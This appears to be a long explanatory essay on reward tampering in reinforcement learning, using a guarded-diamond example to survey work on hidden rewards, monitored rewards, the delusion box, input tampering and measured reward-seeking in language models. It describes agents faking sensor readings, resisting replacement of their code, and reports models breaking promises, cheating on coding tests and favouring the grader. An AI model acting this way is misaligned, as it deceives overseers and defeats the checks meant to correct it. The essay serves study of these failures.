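If the two worlds are equally likely, the expected reward is 0.5 at every step, so the learner's utility is ½ · 1/(1 − γ), or 50 when γ is 0.99. An agent that knows which world it is in receives 0.5 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a utility of ½ + γ/(1 − γ), or 99.5. The learner's regret is therefore 49.5. After the conversion, the informed agent also receives 0.5 at every step, because the converted reward averages over both worlds even when the agent knows which one it is in. The learner's regret is then 0, although it has learned nothing.

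The same can happen with the diamond. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a diamond behind a looped camera survives with probability 0.5 or with probability 1. The converted reward for looping is 0.75, so the agent guards and gets 0.9 per step. An agent that knew which world it was in would get 0.9 in the first and 1 in the second, an average of 0.95. If the agent can only watch, it will get 0.05 less than this average per step, however often the situation repeats.

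### Rewards for observable differences

The good and bad states in Kosoy's example differ in reward but not in anything the agent could ever detect. She fixes this by attaching rewards to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state gives the probability of every future observation under every course of action the agent could take. It is in effect a full row of the system-dynamics matrix behind PSRs. Two hidden states that the agent could never tell apart by any experiment are the same instrumental state. The diamond example's four hidden states therefore reduce to two if the agent can only watch, and to three if it can also inspect the pedestal.

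An instrumental reward function is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. "Affine" means that a mixture of two states is worth the same mixture of their values:

*R*(*pμ* + (1 − *p*)*ν*) = *p* *R*(*μ*) + (1 − *p*) *R*(*ν*)

Kosoy requires this because no observation can distinguish a mixture from a lottery between its parts. A reward that differed between the two would again depend on something undetectable, as does the reward for holding the fair coin when the agent sees only one toss. Continuity means that two environments that behave alike for long enough receive nearly the same reward.

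For a finite POMDP, these requirements amount to Baisero and Amato's condition for PSRs, that the reward must lie in the column space of the outcome matrix. Kosoy's definition is more general in that it doesn't begin with a list of states, so it applies to any model that predicts observations.

Her Theorem 1 connects such rewards to experiments. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score for the history it produces. The average score of any experiment is an instrumental reward function. Conversely, for every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment whose score is an unbiased estimate of the reward, meaning that its average equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. A single run can still be misleading, since the theorem allows individual scores from −2 to 2. Scores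 vary this much because a reward may depend on several things that the agent cannot check together, so the experiment picks one at random and scales up the score to compensate.

If inspection is available, a very short experiment can test whether the owner's goal is met: inspect the pedestal, score 1 if the diamond is there, and stop. If the owner also wants the camera to be working, no experiment can test whether both conditions are met.

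An agent may damage the thing it wants by looking at it. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants there to be paperclips inside a closed box. Levers on the outside move manipulators that can bend scrap metal into shape, but mice inside the box cause damage. Sounds from the box give the agent only hints about the result. It can open a shutter and look through a window, but this makes the manipulators thrash about and ruin the metal. The agent can open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, but to get paperclips it must keep the shutter closed most of the time and leave them unseen. An agent rewarded for seeing paperclips would have no reason to do that.

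Kosoy also considers "semi-instrumental" rewards, which depend on the history as well as the instrumental state. For example, images of the diamond might count only if the agent has never looped the camera feed. An agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate such a reward again. The class is also very permissive, since every policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward. Kosoy therefore regards rewards that depend only on the instrumental state as the better model of goal-directed behaviour.

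### What it costs to check

Being able to estimate a reward doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn to earn it. Kosoy's Theorem 2 gives such a guarantee under three main assumptions:

- The agent sees which state it is in, but only as a label whose meaning it may not know.
- There are no traps, meaning mistakes from which the agent can never recover.
- The expected length of the reward-estimating experiment has an upper limit.

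The first assumption seems odd for a hidden reward. Kosoy's example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver until it weighs some.

Under these assumptions, some policy's regret per step falls to zero as γ approaches 1, roughly as fast as the cube root of 1 − γ. For rewards the agent perceives, the corresponding bound falls as the square root of 1 − γ. If the agent looks about a million steps ahead, so that 1 − γ is one millionth, the cube root is 0.01 and the square root is 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound also grows with the length of the experiment, the difficulty of recovering from mistakes and the variety of reward functions the agent considers possible.

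The proof in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* explains the slower rate. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. It then runs the experiment during an "interlude". With more frequent interludes, the agent learns more about what the reward is but has less time to earn it.

The diamond example violates two of the assumptions. Theft of the diamond is a trap because it can't be undone unless someone resets the scene, and the state can't be determined from the camera images. Kosoy left hidden states to later work.

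### Observations that reveal the state

Other theorists have studied learning with hidden states, mostly for rewards that the agent sees. In the worst case, the number of episodes an agent needs grows exponentially with their length. The hard cases resemble a combination lock that gives no feedback until the whole combination is right. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, identified a large class of easier problems, which they call weakly revealing POMDPs. In essence, any two beliefs *b* and *b*′ must lead to noticeably different predictions:

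‖*O*(*b* − *b*′)‖ ≥ *α* ‖*b* − *b*′‖

Here *O* turns a belief into probabilities for the next observation, the bars denote the size of a difference, and *α* is a positive number. For a sensor that identifies which of two states holds, *α* is 1 if the sensor is always right and 0.2 if it is right 60% of the time in each state. In a broader version of the condition, the agent may need several steps of acting and observing to tell states apart.

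Liu and colleagues prove that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy for any such problem in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data reasonably well, acts on the most favourable one, and discards models that the results contradict. The guarantee doesn't cover computing time, and finding the best policy can be intractable even when the model is known.

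The reward in this theory is a known function of the observation, so the theory doesn't directly cover the owner's goal. It is relevant because the PSR of a weakly revealing POMDP has as many core tests as the POMDP has states, and can therefore express every reward defined on those states. The designer still has to specify the desired reward in terms of observable consequences, because a learned model's states have no labels.

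The condition can also be stricter than necessary for a goal. The diamond example fails it even with inspection. But if we merge the two states in which the diamond is present, the resulting three states satisfy the condition and still support the owner's original goal.

An agent that can accept a penalty to measure the state does better. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) proves that when the reward depends only on the observed part of the state, this ability makes a finite problem revealing within two steps, with an *α* of 1.

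When an agent must act to get information, some extra regret is unavoidable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, compared problems in which a single observation is informative with those that need several steps. Over *T* episodes, total regret can be as low as about √*T* in the first kind, but they proved that in the second kind it must grow at least as fast as *T* to the power 2/3 in the worst case. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, these are 1,000 and 10,000, the same tenfold gap as between Kosoy's two rates. The settings differ, but in both of them the actions that inform the agent may not be the ones that earn reward.

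### Rewards that are only sometimes shown

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that see the state but often not the reward, the reverse of the usual difficulty. The environment produces a reward at every step, and a monitor, such as a person or a set of sensors, either shows it to the agent or shows nothing. The monitor has its own states, and using it may incur a penalty. The agent's goal is to maximise all the rewards, seen and unseen, minus any penalties. For example, if a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill still counts against it even though nobody tells it so.

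How an agent interprets unseen rewards matters a great deal. In a small example, one round trip gives rewards of −10 on one leg and +2 on the other, while a second gives −1 and +1. An agent that counts unseen rewards as zero can ask for monitoring only on the profitable leg of each trip. The first trip then appears to earn 2 and the second 1, although the first actually loses 8 and the second breaks even.

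Parisi and colleagues compared five ways of treating an unseen reward in three versions of a 3×3 grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step of monitoring subtracted 0.2. Two versions had penalty cells that subtracted 10, and in one of these the agent had to press a button to switch the monitor on or off. They trained each agent 100 times for 10,000 steps, and each method settled on the same behaviour every time.

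| Treatment of an unseen reward | No penalties | Penalties | Penalties and button | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | Failed | Failed | Failed | Walks through penalty cells unmonitored |
| Learn nothing from that step | Failed | Failed | Failed | Keeps paying for monitoring, or moves at random without it |
| Value task and monitoring separately, maximise the sum | Solved | Solved | Failed | Gets stuck against a wall |
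| Value them separately, put the task first | Solved | Solved | Failed | Leaves the monitor on |
| Predict it from rewards seen earlier | Solved | Solved | Solved | None |

The last method keeps a running average of the rewards the agent has observed for each state and action, regardless of what the monitor was doing. An agent that once lost 10 points on a cell therefore expects to lose them there even when it isn't being monitored. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds an optimal policy if the agent can keep returning to every situation, the monitor sometimes shows the reward for each action in each state, and the rewards it shows are always correct. Inspecting the pedestal meets the last condition, but the camera doesn't, because a looped feed can show a diamond that is gone.

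The agent also needs a reason to seek information about its rewards. Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, assuming that an untried option is good until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a grid with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away, where the agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. An optimistic agent values both coins equally, takes the nearer one and never learns that the other is worth more. The agent cannot find the best policy without pressing the button, even though doing so reduces its immediate reward.

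Some rewards are never visible to the agent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for these cases. In some episodes the agent tries to see rewards it hasn't yet seen. In the others it acts on what it knows and assumes that every unseen reward has the lowest possible value. The paper proves a polynomial limit on the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best policy under this worst-case assumption. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance that the monitor shows a reward, so an agent that sees one reward in twenty may need about twenty times as long as one that sees them all. The algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the other five.

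In the diamond example without inspection, this rule gives every looped state a reward of 0, so the agent guards. It would also guard if looping were harmless, so the guarantee concerns the worst case, not the owner's actual reward. Kazemipour and colleagues accept this limitation and illustrate it with an agent that settles for gold bars because it can never see whether another path leads to a snake or to a more valuable treasure chest.

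In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tried extrapolation instead. They trained a neural network to predict rewards for a robot that waters plants in a room where only the left half has a monitor. This problem is unsolvable by the formal definition because, given everything the robot sees, it could still be true that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot nevertheless learned to water plants equally well on both sides, and the network's errors were about the same size in each half.

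In the next experiment, the unmonitored half contained cacti, and watering one lost the robot a point. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though they looked different to it. The error in the unmonitored half was about two billion times the error in the monitored half. The first problem was solvable because the network tended to treat the two halves alike. The robot had no way to tell that this tendency was right for plants and wrong for cacti.

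Making the robot more cautious helped in a further test that added unfamiliar plants to the unmonitored half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and optimised the robot's behaviour for the most pessimistic of ten drawn at random. The robot kept watering ordinary plants, but the unfamiliar plant it had watered most was now watered about a fifth as often. The method depends on the models' predictions differing for unfamiliar things, so it has no effect if they all make the same mistake.

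### Results the agent will not live to see

Kosoy tests her proposal on a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. The robot will never observe whether the person escaped. She concludes that instrumental rewards, as she defined them, don't appear to support this sacrifice.

The formalism assumes that observations go on forever, so we have to decide what a destroyed robot observes. If it receives a "dead" signal at every step, all futures after its destruction look identical, which makes them a single instrumental state with a single reward, whether the person lives or dies. A semi-instrumental reward could give credit for having blocked the bullets, but it would do so regardless of the outcome. The worst-case rule of Kazemipour and colleagues would be no better, because it would assign the lowest reward to everything after the robot's destruction.

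Kosoy considers three possible solutions. In the first, the robot models itself as a "ghost" that still observes the room but can no longer affect it. A robot that prefers simple hypotheses might arrive at this model by itself, for instance by extrapolating its camera's view past its own shutdown. She calls this a "very fragile construct".

The second is to allow many "dead" states that look the same but have different rewards. The robot can then reason that the person probably survives in some of them, and sacrifice itself for that reason. This is an ordinary state-based objective, and Kosoy says it solves the problem "at a high cost", because there is no longer any guarantee that the agent can learn.

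She prefers the third, delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand decisions to an external advisor who knows which irreversible actions are acceptable. Rewards for living states would still have to be instrumental, while those for dead states could be anything. She thought it plausible that a regret bound could be proved for this arrangement, but left the proof to future work. Such an agent would also assist if the advisor acted to shut it down. The agent cannot learn by trial and error that a sacrifice is worth making, so it has to learn this from the advisor.

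Kosoy's later work with Appel, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, describes agents whose hypotheses concern physical states and computations, including which computations the universe runs. According to the 2025 essay *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an agent of the earlier kind may care about things it doesn't observe, but its reward is still "ultimately defined in terms of its own actions and observations". A physicalist agent's reward isn't restricted this way, so two worlds can differ in value even after the agent is gone.

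The framework's monotonicity principle implies that an agent can never prefer that a computation not run, but people do want some things, such as suffering, not to happen. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection and said every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", though the framework remained her best guess.

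## What does an agent rewarded for its observations do when it can alter its sensors?

An agent that plans to maximise a score on its observations will alter its sensors if it can and if the altered readings score higher than doing the task would. If the agent gets one point for every image of the diamond, looping the camera is worth 1 per step and guarding the diamond is worth 0.9, so it loops the camera. After looping, it correctly assigns a probability of 0.5 to the diamond being there, but its objective doesn't depend on that belief.

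The agent has little incentive to loop here because guarding works well. If guarding kept the diamond safe only 60% of the time, the agent's gain from looping would rise from 0.1 to 0.4 per step, and if guarding never failed, it would gain nothing. An image-based objective therefore becomes less reliable as the task gets harder for the agent.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which agents would use a "delusion box", a more general version of the looped camera. The box sits between the environment and the agent, and the agent can program it to turn any incoming observation into any other. The agents in the paper are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable environment consistent with its history. These agents plan perfectly, so differences in their behaviour come from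 their objectives, not from limited skill.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. Suppose it gives probability *P* to the existence of a delusion box, and expects an average reward of *r̄* if there is a box but it works honestly. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least *P* × 1, because a working box delivers the maximum reward. If it works honestly, it can expect at most

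*P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*) × 1

The last term is deliberately generous to honesty, since it assumes that honest work earns the maximum in any world without a box. Even so, using the box is better once

*P* > 1 ÷ (2 − *r̄*)

The threshold is about 0.91 for an honest reward of 0.9 and about 0.67 for an honest reward of 0.5. It is below 1 whenever the honest reward is less than the maximum. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, adds that the agent can bring *P* as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, so it will eventually cross any threshold below 1 if the box is real.

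An actual agent may switch to looping the camera sooner. Suppose an attempt to loop the camera succeeds with probability *P*, and a failed attempt leaves the camera working and the diamond unguarded. The expected score per step is *P* + 0.5 × (1 − *P*), which exceeds the 0.9 for guarding when *P* is above 0.8.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations satisfy some goal, and each step of delay halves the score. If reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps and faking the right observations with it takes three, the box is worth trying when *P* exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. Their prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence. In the diamond example, it would loop the camera because it cannot be sure what the first image after guarding will show.

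Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. Its score rises as its observations rule out more of the environments it considers possible, and it learns little from observations it has programmed itself. This agent would guard the diamond, but only because it would learn something from the first image. If it could guard less carefully, keeping the camera working but leaving an even chance of losing the diamond, it would prefer to do so because it would learn more from the image. Hibbard objects that this objective is too specialised for designers who want an agent to do other kinds of work.

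Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full proofs. Their result for the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment.

They then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can get the maximum reward at every step, so the only remaining threat to that reward is the replacement of the program that controls the box. In the simplified case they analyse, the only possible replacement is a program that always sets the reward to 0, and the optimal agent behaves exactly like one designed only to preserve its own code. It can do this well because it falsifies only the reward and leaves the rest of its observations intact. By the same reasoning, an agent that had looped the owner's camera would have a reason to stop the owner from repairing it.

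### Changing the score and changing the evidence

Reinforcement-learning agents maximise a reward that arrives from outside. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argues that this goal does not match human goals. One alternative, which Dewey called an observation-utility agent, evaluates each future it predicts using its own utility function on histories of actions and observations.

Suppose the agent could, as a third option, rewrite the program that scores the images so that every image earns a point. The camera would still work, but the diamond would be unguarded.

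| Action | Reward delivered per step | Images scored by the original program | Chance that the diamond is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Loop the camera | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rewrite the scoring program | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises the delivered reward is indifferent between looping the camera and rewriting the program, and prefers both to guarding the diamond. An observation-utility agent judges all three futures by its current program. It won't rewrite that program, because it foresees that it would then see the diamond only half the time. But it will still loop the camera, because a looped image satisfies the original program as well as a true one does.

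Observation-utility agents therefore have no reason to tamper with the function that scores their observations, but they still have a reason to tamper with the observations. Dewey instead proposed a value learner, which starts out unsure of its utility function and learns it from whatever its designers define as evidence. It may have the same problem if that evidence comes through a sensor it can control.

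### A formal account of input tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as two separate problems. The agent may change the reward function itself, or it may change the information that the reward function receives. To describe the second problem, they split the usual hidden state in two:

*oₜ* = *O*(*sₜ*; *θₜ*)

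Here *sₜ* contains the features of the world that matter for the task, and *θₜ* describes how the observation depends on them. The reward is a function of the observations and actions. An agent tampers with the input if it moves *θₜ* outside the range the designers intended. In the diamond example, *s* is "present" or "gone" and *θ* is "working" or "looped", which gives the four hidden states, and the intended range for *θ* contains only "working".

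The definition of tampering depends on what designers intend, because physics alone doesn't separate tampering from ordinary use. An agent that turns its head also changes how its observations depend on the world, and designers will usually allow that. An agent that holds a photograph in front of a camera changes the link between the image and the diamond. The camera still correctly shows whatever is in front of it, so a self-test of the camera would not detect this kind of tampering.

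Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause it and the event increases the agent's observed reward. They look for such goals in causal diagrams, where arrows run from causes to effects. Here, a path runs from the agent's action through *θ* and the observation to the reward. They therefore conclude in Claim 6 that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs. They write "may" because such a path is necessary for the goal but not sufficient.

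A small grid containing rocks, one diamond and a goal area shows that this can happen. The intended task is to push diamonds into the goal area. The agent can see only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. When the agent steps on a particular tile, a fake diamond appears in one part of its view and stays there as the agent moves, as if someone had taped a small picture to the camera lens. To get the most reward, the agent keeps stepping on that tile until fake diamonds fill its view, then walks to the goal area without having to move the real diamond.

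### When the agent needs its own sensors

An agent often has to see the world to earn its reward, and corrupting its observations makes the world harder to see. Everitt and colleagues note that this gives the agent some reason to leave its sensors alone, provided it and its reward function use the same observations.

Suppose the diamond agent runs for 100 steps, but after 50 it must find a charger, and it needs a live camera image to find one. If it loops its only camera, it scores 50 before its battery runs out. If it guards the diamond, it can expect 90, so it guards, even though its objective hasn't changed. Now suppose the owner gives the agent a second camera for getting around but keeps scoring the images from the first. The agent can loop the first camera, find its charger with the second, and score 100.

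The protection is weak even with a single camera. An agent that has memorised the way to the charger no longer needs a live image, so it can loop the camera's footage without losing anything. The protection is also weak for Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, whose delusion box can alter the reward part of an observation and leave the rest unchanged.

During training, language models usually act on one set of observations and are rewarded based on another. A model learning to write code reads the task and its files, while a grading program runs tests on the result. The model doesn't need the grader's input to do the task, so corrupting that input would not interfere with its work.

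### Rewarding the whole history

A history-based objective can rule out looping by withholding points once the agent has looped the camera. Everitt and colleagues state more generally (Claim 7) that if some deterministic policy reliably performs a task, then some history-based reward function avoids the input tampering problem for that task. A history shows whether the agent has followed the policy exactly, so the reward function can reward the agent only while it has. In the grid, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, steps to the right and then stops.

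Everitt and colleagues concede that such a reward function is of little practical use, since anyone who could write it could usually program the policy directly. Designers use rewards because they hope the agent will find a good method they don't know. A rule against looping is easier to write because it lists only forbidden actions, but the agent may know other ways to tamper. If it can hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, it will score 1 per step without looping the feed.

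One history-based reward lies between these extremes and comes from averaging the owner's state-based reward over a correct belief about hidden states. It scores guarding above looping, and also above hanging the photograph if hanging it leaves the diamond unguarded, without prescribing a method. History-based rewards can therefore solve the problem in principle, but designers can calculate this one only from a model that includes hidden states. They have to supply the knowledge about those states that an observation-based objective was supposed to make unnecessary. Designers who reward the agent's own beliefs try to get this knowledge from the agent instead.

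### Adding more sensors

The owner could also install more cameras and give a point only when all of them show the diamond. Suppose each attempt to loop a camera succeeds independently with probability 0.95, and a failed attempt leaves that camera truthful. If the agent tries to loop all *n* cameras and leaves the diamond unguarded, its expected score per step is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95ⁿ

The first term covers the cases where the diamond survives, and the second covers those where it is gone but every camera is looped. With four cameras the score is 0.91, still better than guarding. With five it is 0.89, so the agent guards. But if the agent becomes more skilled and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99, the owner needs 23 cameras to make guarding the better choice. If all the feeds pass through one recorder that the agent can control, no number of cameras is enough.

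One measurement that the agent can't influence is more useful than many that it can. Suppose the owner inspects the pedestal in person in a fraction *p* of runs and deducts *F* points per step if the diamond is gone. The expected score is 0.9 − 0.1*pF* for guarding and 1 − 0.5*pF* for looping, so guarding is better when *pF* is above 0.25. Inspecting one run in twenty is enough if the deduction is more than 5 points per step. This assumes the agent can't predict, mislead or obstruct the owner.

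Better measurement rarely removes the problem completely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a substitute reward unhackable if increasing its expected total can never decrease the expected total of the true reward. Counting images is hackable, since switching from guarding to looping raises the image score and lowers the true one. The paper also shows that leaving out some terms of the true reward, or ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes, usually doesn't produce an unhackable substitute.

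In an early machine-learning example, which OpenAI described in 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People compared short video clips of its attempts, and training reinforced the behaviour they preferred. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers applied a typical fix by adding visual cues to help the evaluators judge depth, which solved the problem for that camera and task.

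### Does training on a reward produce an agent that seeks it?

The robot hand learned movements that looked good on video because its training reinforced them, even though it had no concept of a reward or a camera. The agents described by Ring and Orseau and by Everitt and colleagues instead choose their actions by predicting the reward that will follow. An influential objection from 2022 is that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents.

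According to this objection, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and a trained system need not want it. If an agent has earned its rewards by guarding a diamond, they have reinforced its attention to diamonds and thieves, and it may never have considered the reward itself. If it later discovers that it can loop the camera's footage, it will foresee that doing so would leave the diamond unguarded and decide against it. Training does select for high reward, but it selects equally for everything that goes along with high reward, so this doesn't show that the agent will want reward. Humans, for example, mostly pursue things other than genetic fitness, even though natural selection favoured it.

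*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, records the writer Gwern's opposite view that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do make reward the target. Part of the disagreement is about algorithms, since a planner that searches for high predicted reward chooses by reward, while a system in which reward only adjusts habits does not necessarily do so.

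One premise of the objection is weaker for language models. Their pretraining text covers rewards, graders and tests, so they can reason about what a grader will reward before reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen that reasoning from the start. Such reasoning is also useful on many tasks, whereas attention to diamonds helps only on tasks involving diamonds. Whether training strengthens this reasoning in practice is an empirical question.

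The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI. It measures how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. A model that optimises for its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intent will behave identically as long as the grader and developers agree, so the experiment makes them disagree.

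The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and another party, such as the users or the company's leadership, wants the opposite. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The researchers measured reward-seeking as the difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how an AI system responds, so the models have no example to imitate.

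Each part of this design avoids a problem. If the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, the model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested. If the documents described only that preference, the model might infer that users shared it and follow it for their sake.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified which party each version had learned to please. It was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader.

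They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The first tests involved harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, which suggests that the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

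In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. After reading that the grader rewards task completion and that leadership wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. After reading the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any documents, so the documents mainly made the model more honest when they described a grader that rewarded honesty, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task completed.

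The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests while being trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table shows how far each model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour measured | Earlier or original version | Later or cheating version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 checkpoints | Breaking a promise | 16 | 78 |
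| gpt-oss-120b | Coding style | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Coding style | 2 | 15 |

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although that would not easily explain why the effect grew during training. The study's own summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives a simpler demonstration. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after a stray block of data indicated that a grader was rewarding even numbers.

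These findings are evidence against the idea that a trained model will be indifferent to how it is scored, but they don't establish that any model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it tries to please the grader for any reason, including to protect some other goal from further training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The experiments also measured whether models obey the grader's supposed preferences, not whether they interfere with the grader. So the original objection may still be right that models rarely try to increase the reward signal itself. The diamond's owner would still be at risk, because a model that does whatever satisfies the grader has a reason to loop the camera if it believes the grader looks only at images.

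Models have also begun to interfere with how they are scored. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an independent evaluator, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so some of that reward had depended on taking the grader into account.

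Developers would normally respond to such behaviour by training against it. If they catch the diamond agent looping the camera footage and penalise it, the agent may learn to protect the diamond, or it may learn only that the owner can detect this particular loop. It behaves the same either way until it finds another way to alter the image, and the owner can't tell from the camera which it has learned. Some researchers therefore look for signs of tampering in a model's internal representations.

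## Does an objective over inferred states remove the reason to tamper?

An objective over inferred states removes the reason to tamper if the agent scores the states its model predicts, the model is correct, and the score ignores the condition of the sensors. Then looping the camera is worth 0.5 per step and guarding the diamond is worth 0.9, so the agent guards. The reason to tamper can return if any of these requirements fails. If the objective scores a belief that the agent will form later from the camera image, the agent may loop the camera even though it knows this will probably harm the diamond.

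### Scoring the states of a model

Hibbard proposed such objectives, which he called model-based utility functions, as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. He took the idea from the way he thinks about his dogs. When they are out of sight in the kitchen, he uses his mental model of them to judge that they are reasonably happy, so he has a motive to keep that model accurate.

The agent computes its score in two steps. It first picks the most probable model *q* of its environment, given its history *h*:

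λ(*h*) = the *q* that maximises P(*h* | *q*) × 2^(−|*q*|)

P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the model produces the observations in *h*, given the actions in *h*. For example, if a model gives observation 1 with probability 0.8 and observation 0 with probability 0.2 whatever the agent does, the sequence 1, 0, 1 has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The second factor halves the weight for each extra bit in the model's length, |*q*|, so shorter models get more weight.

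The agent then averages a utility over the model's internal states:

*u*(*h*) = Σ*_z* P(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u_q*(*h*, *z*)

Here *z* is a possible sequence of internal states and *u_q* is the score the designers attach to it. In the diamond example, this again gives 0.5 per step after looping. The history has to include the agent's actions, because otherwise a diamond image from a looped camera would count as much as one from a working camera.

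In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment has a hidden variable that is either true or false. The environment redraws it at random every fourth step and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The agent sees the variable through a sensor, which it can override with any value, and it earns a point whenever it correctly guesses the variable's next value. If it leaves the sensor alone, it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875. If it overrides the sensor permanently, it has to guess blindly and averages 0.5.

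The agent can also learn that the sensor differs from the variable it measures. If the agent overrides the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the reading returns to its earlier value. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so an accurate model has to include a separate variable for it, and the designers can base their score on that variable.

In the example, the agent never gains by overriding the sensor, but it doesn't always lose by it either. Once it knows when the redraws happen, it needs only one unaltered reading in every four, so it could fake the other three and still average 0.875. Hibbard notes the more extreme case of a deterministic environment, where an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations and so has no reason to protect their accuracy.

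In both of his examples, the agent's actions don't affect the hidden variable, so only the agent's need for information protects the sensor. In the diamond example, the sensor is protected because guarding the diamond makes it more likely to survive. If the diamond survived with probability 0.9 either way, the owner's objective would give guarding and looping the same score, because scoring states removes the reward for tampering without adding a penalty.

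Hibbard acknowledges that he argues by example and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will leave their sensors alone. He also admits that designers can't write a model-based utility function without assuming something about the environment. They write the function before the agent has learned its model, so they have to describe what they care about in terms that should later match something in the model. To specify a person, for example, they could give a name, physical description and photographs. The description may match nothing in the model, or several things.

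### Scores that depend on the sensors

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put part of Hibbard's argument in general form. They divide the state into an inner state *š* and a "self-delusion" *d*, which describes how the reward that the agent receives differs from the one it should receive. If the utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action is

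*V*(*a*) = Σ*_š* P(*š* | *a*) *u*(*š*)

The self-delusion has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

Everitt and Hutter also show why the condition is necessary. In their counterexample, the utility of a state is the reward that the agent's sensor reports in that state. An agent maximising this utility will jam the sensor at its highest reading, just as the diamond agent loops the camera when its reward is defined over hidden states but depends on the camera's images.

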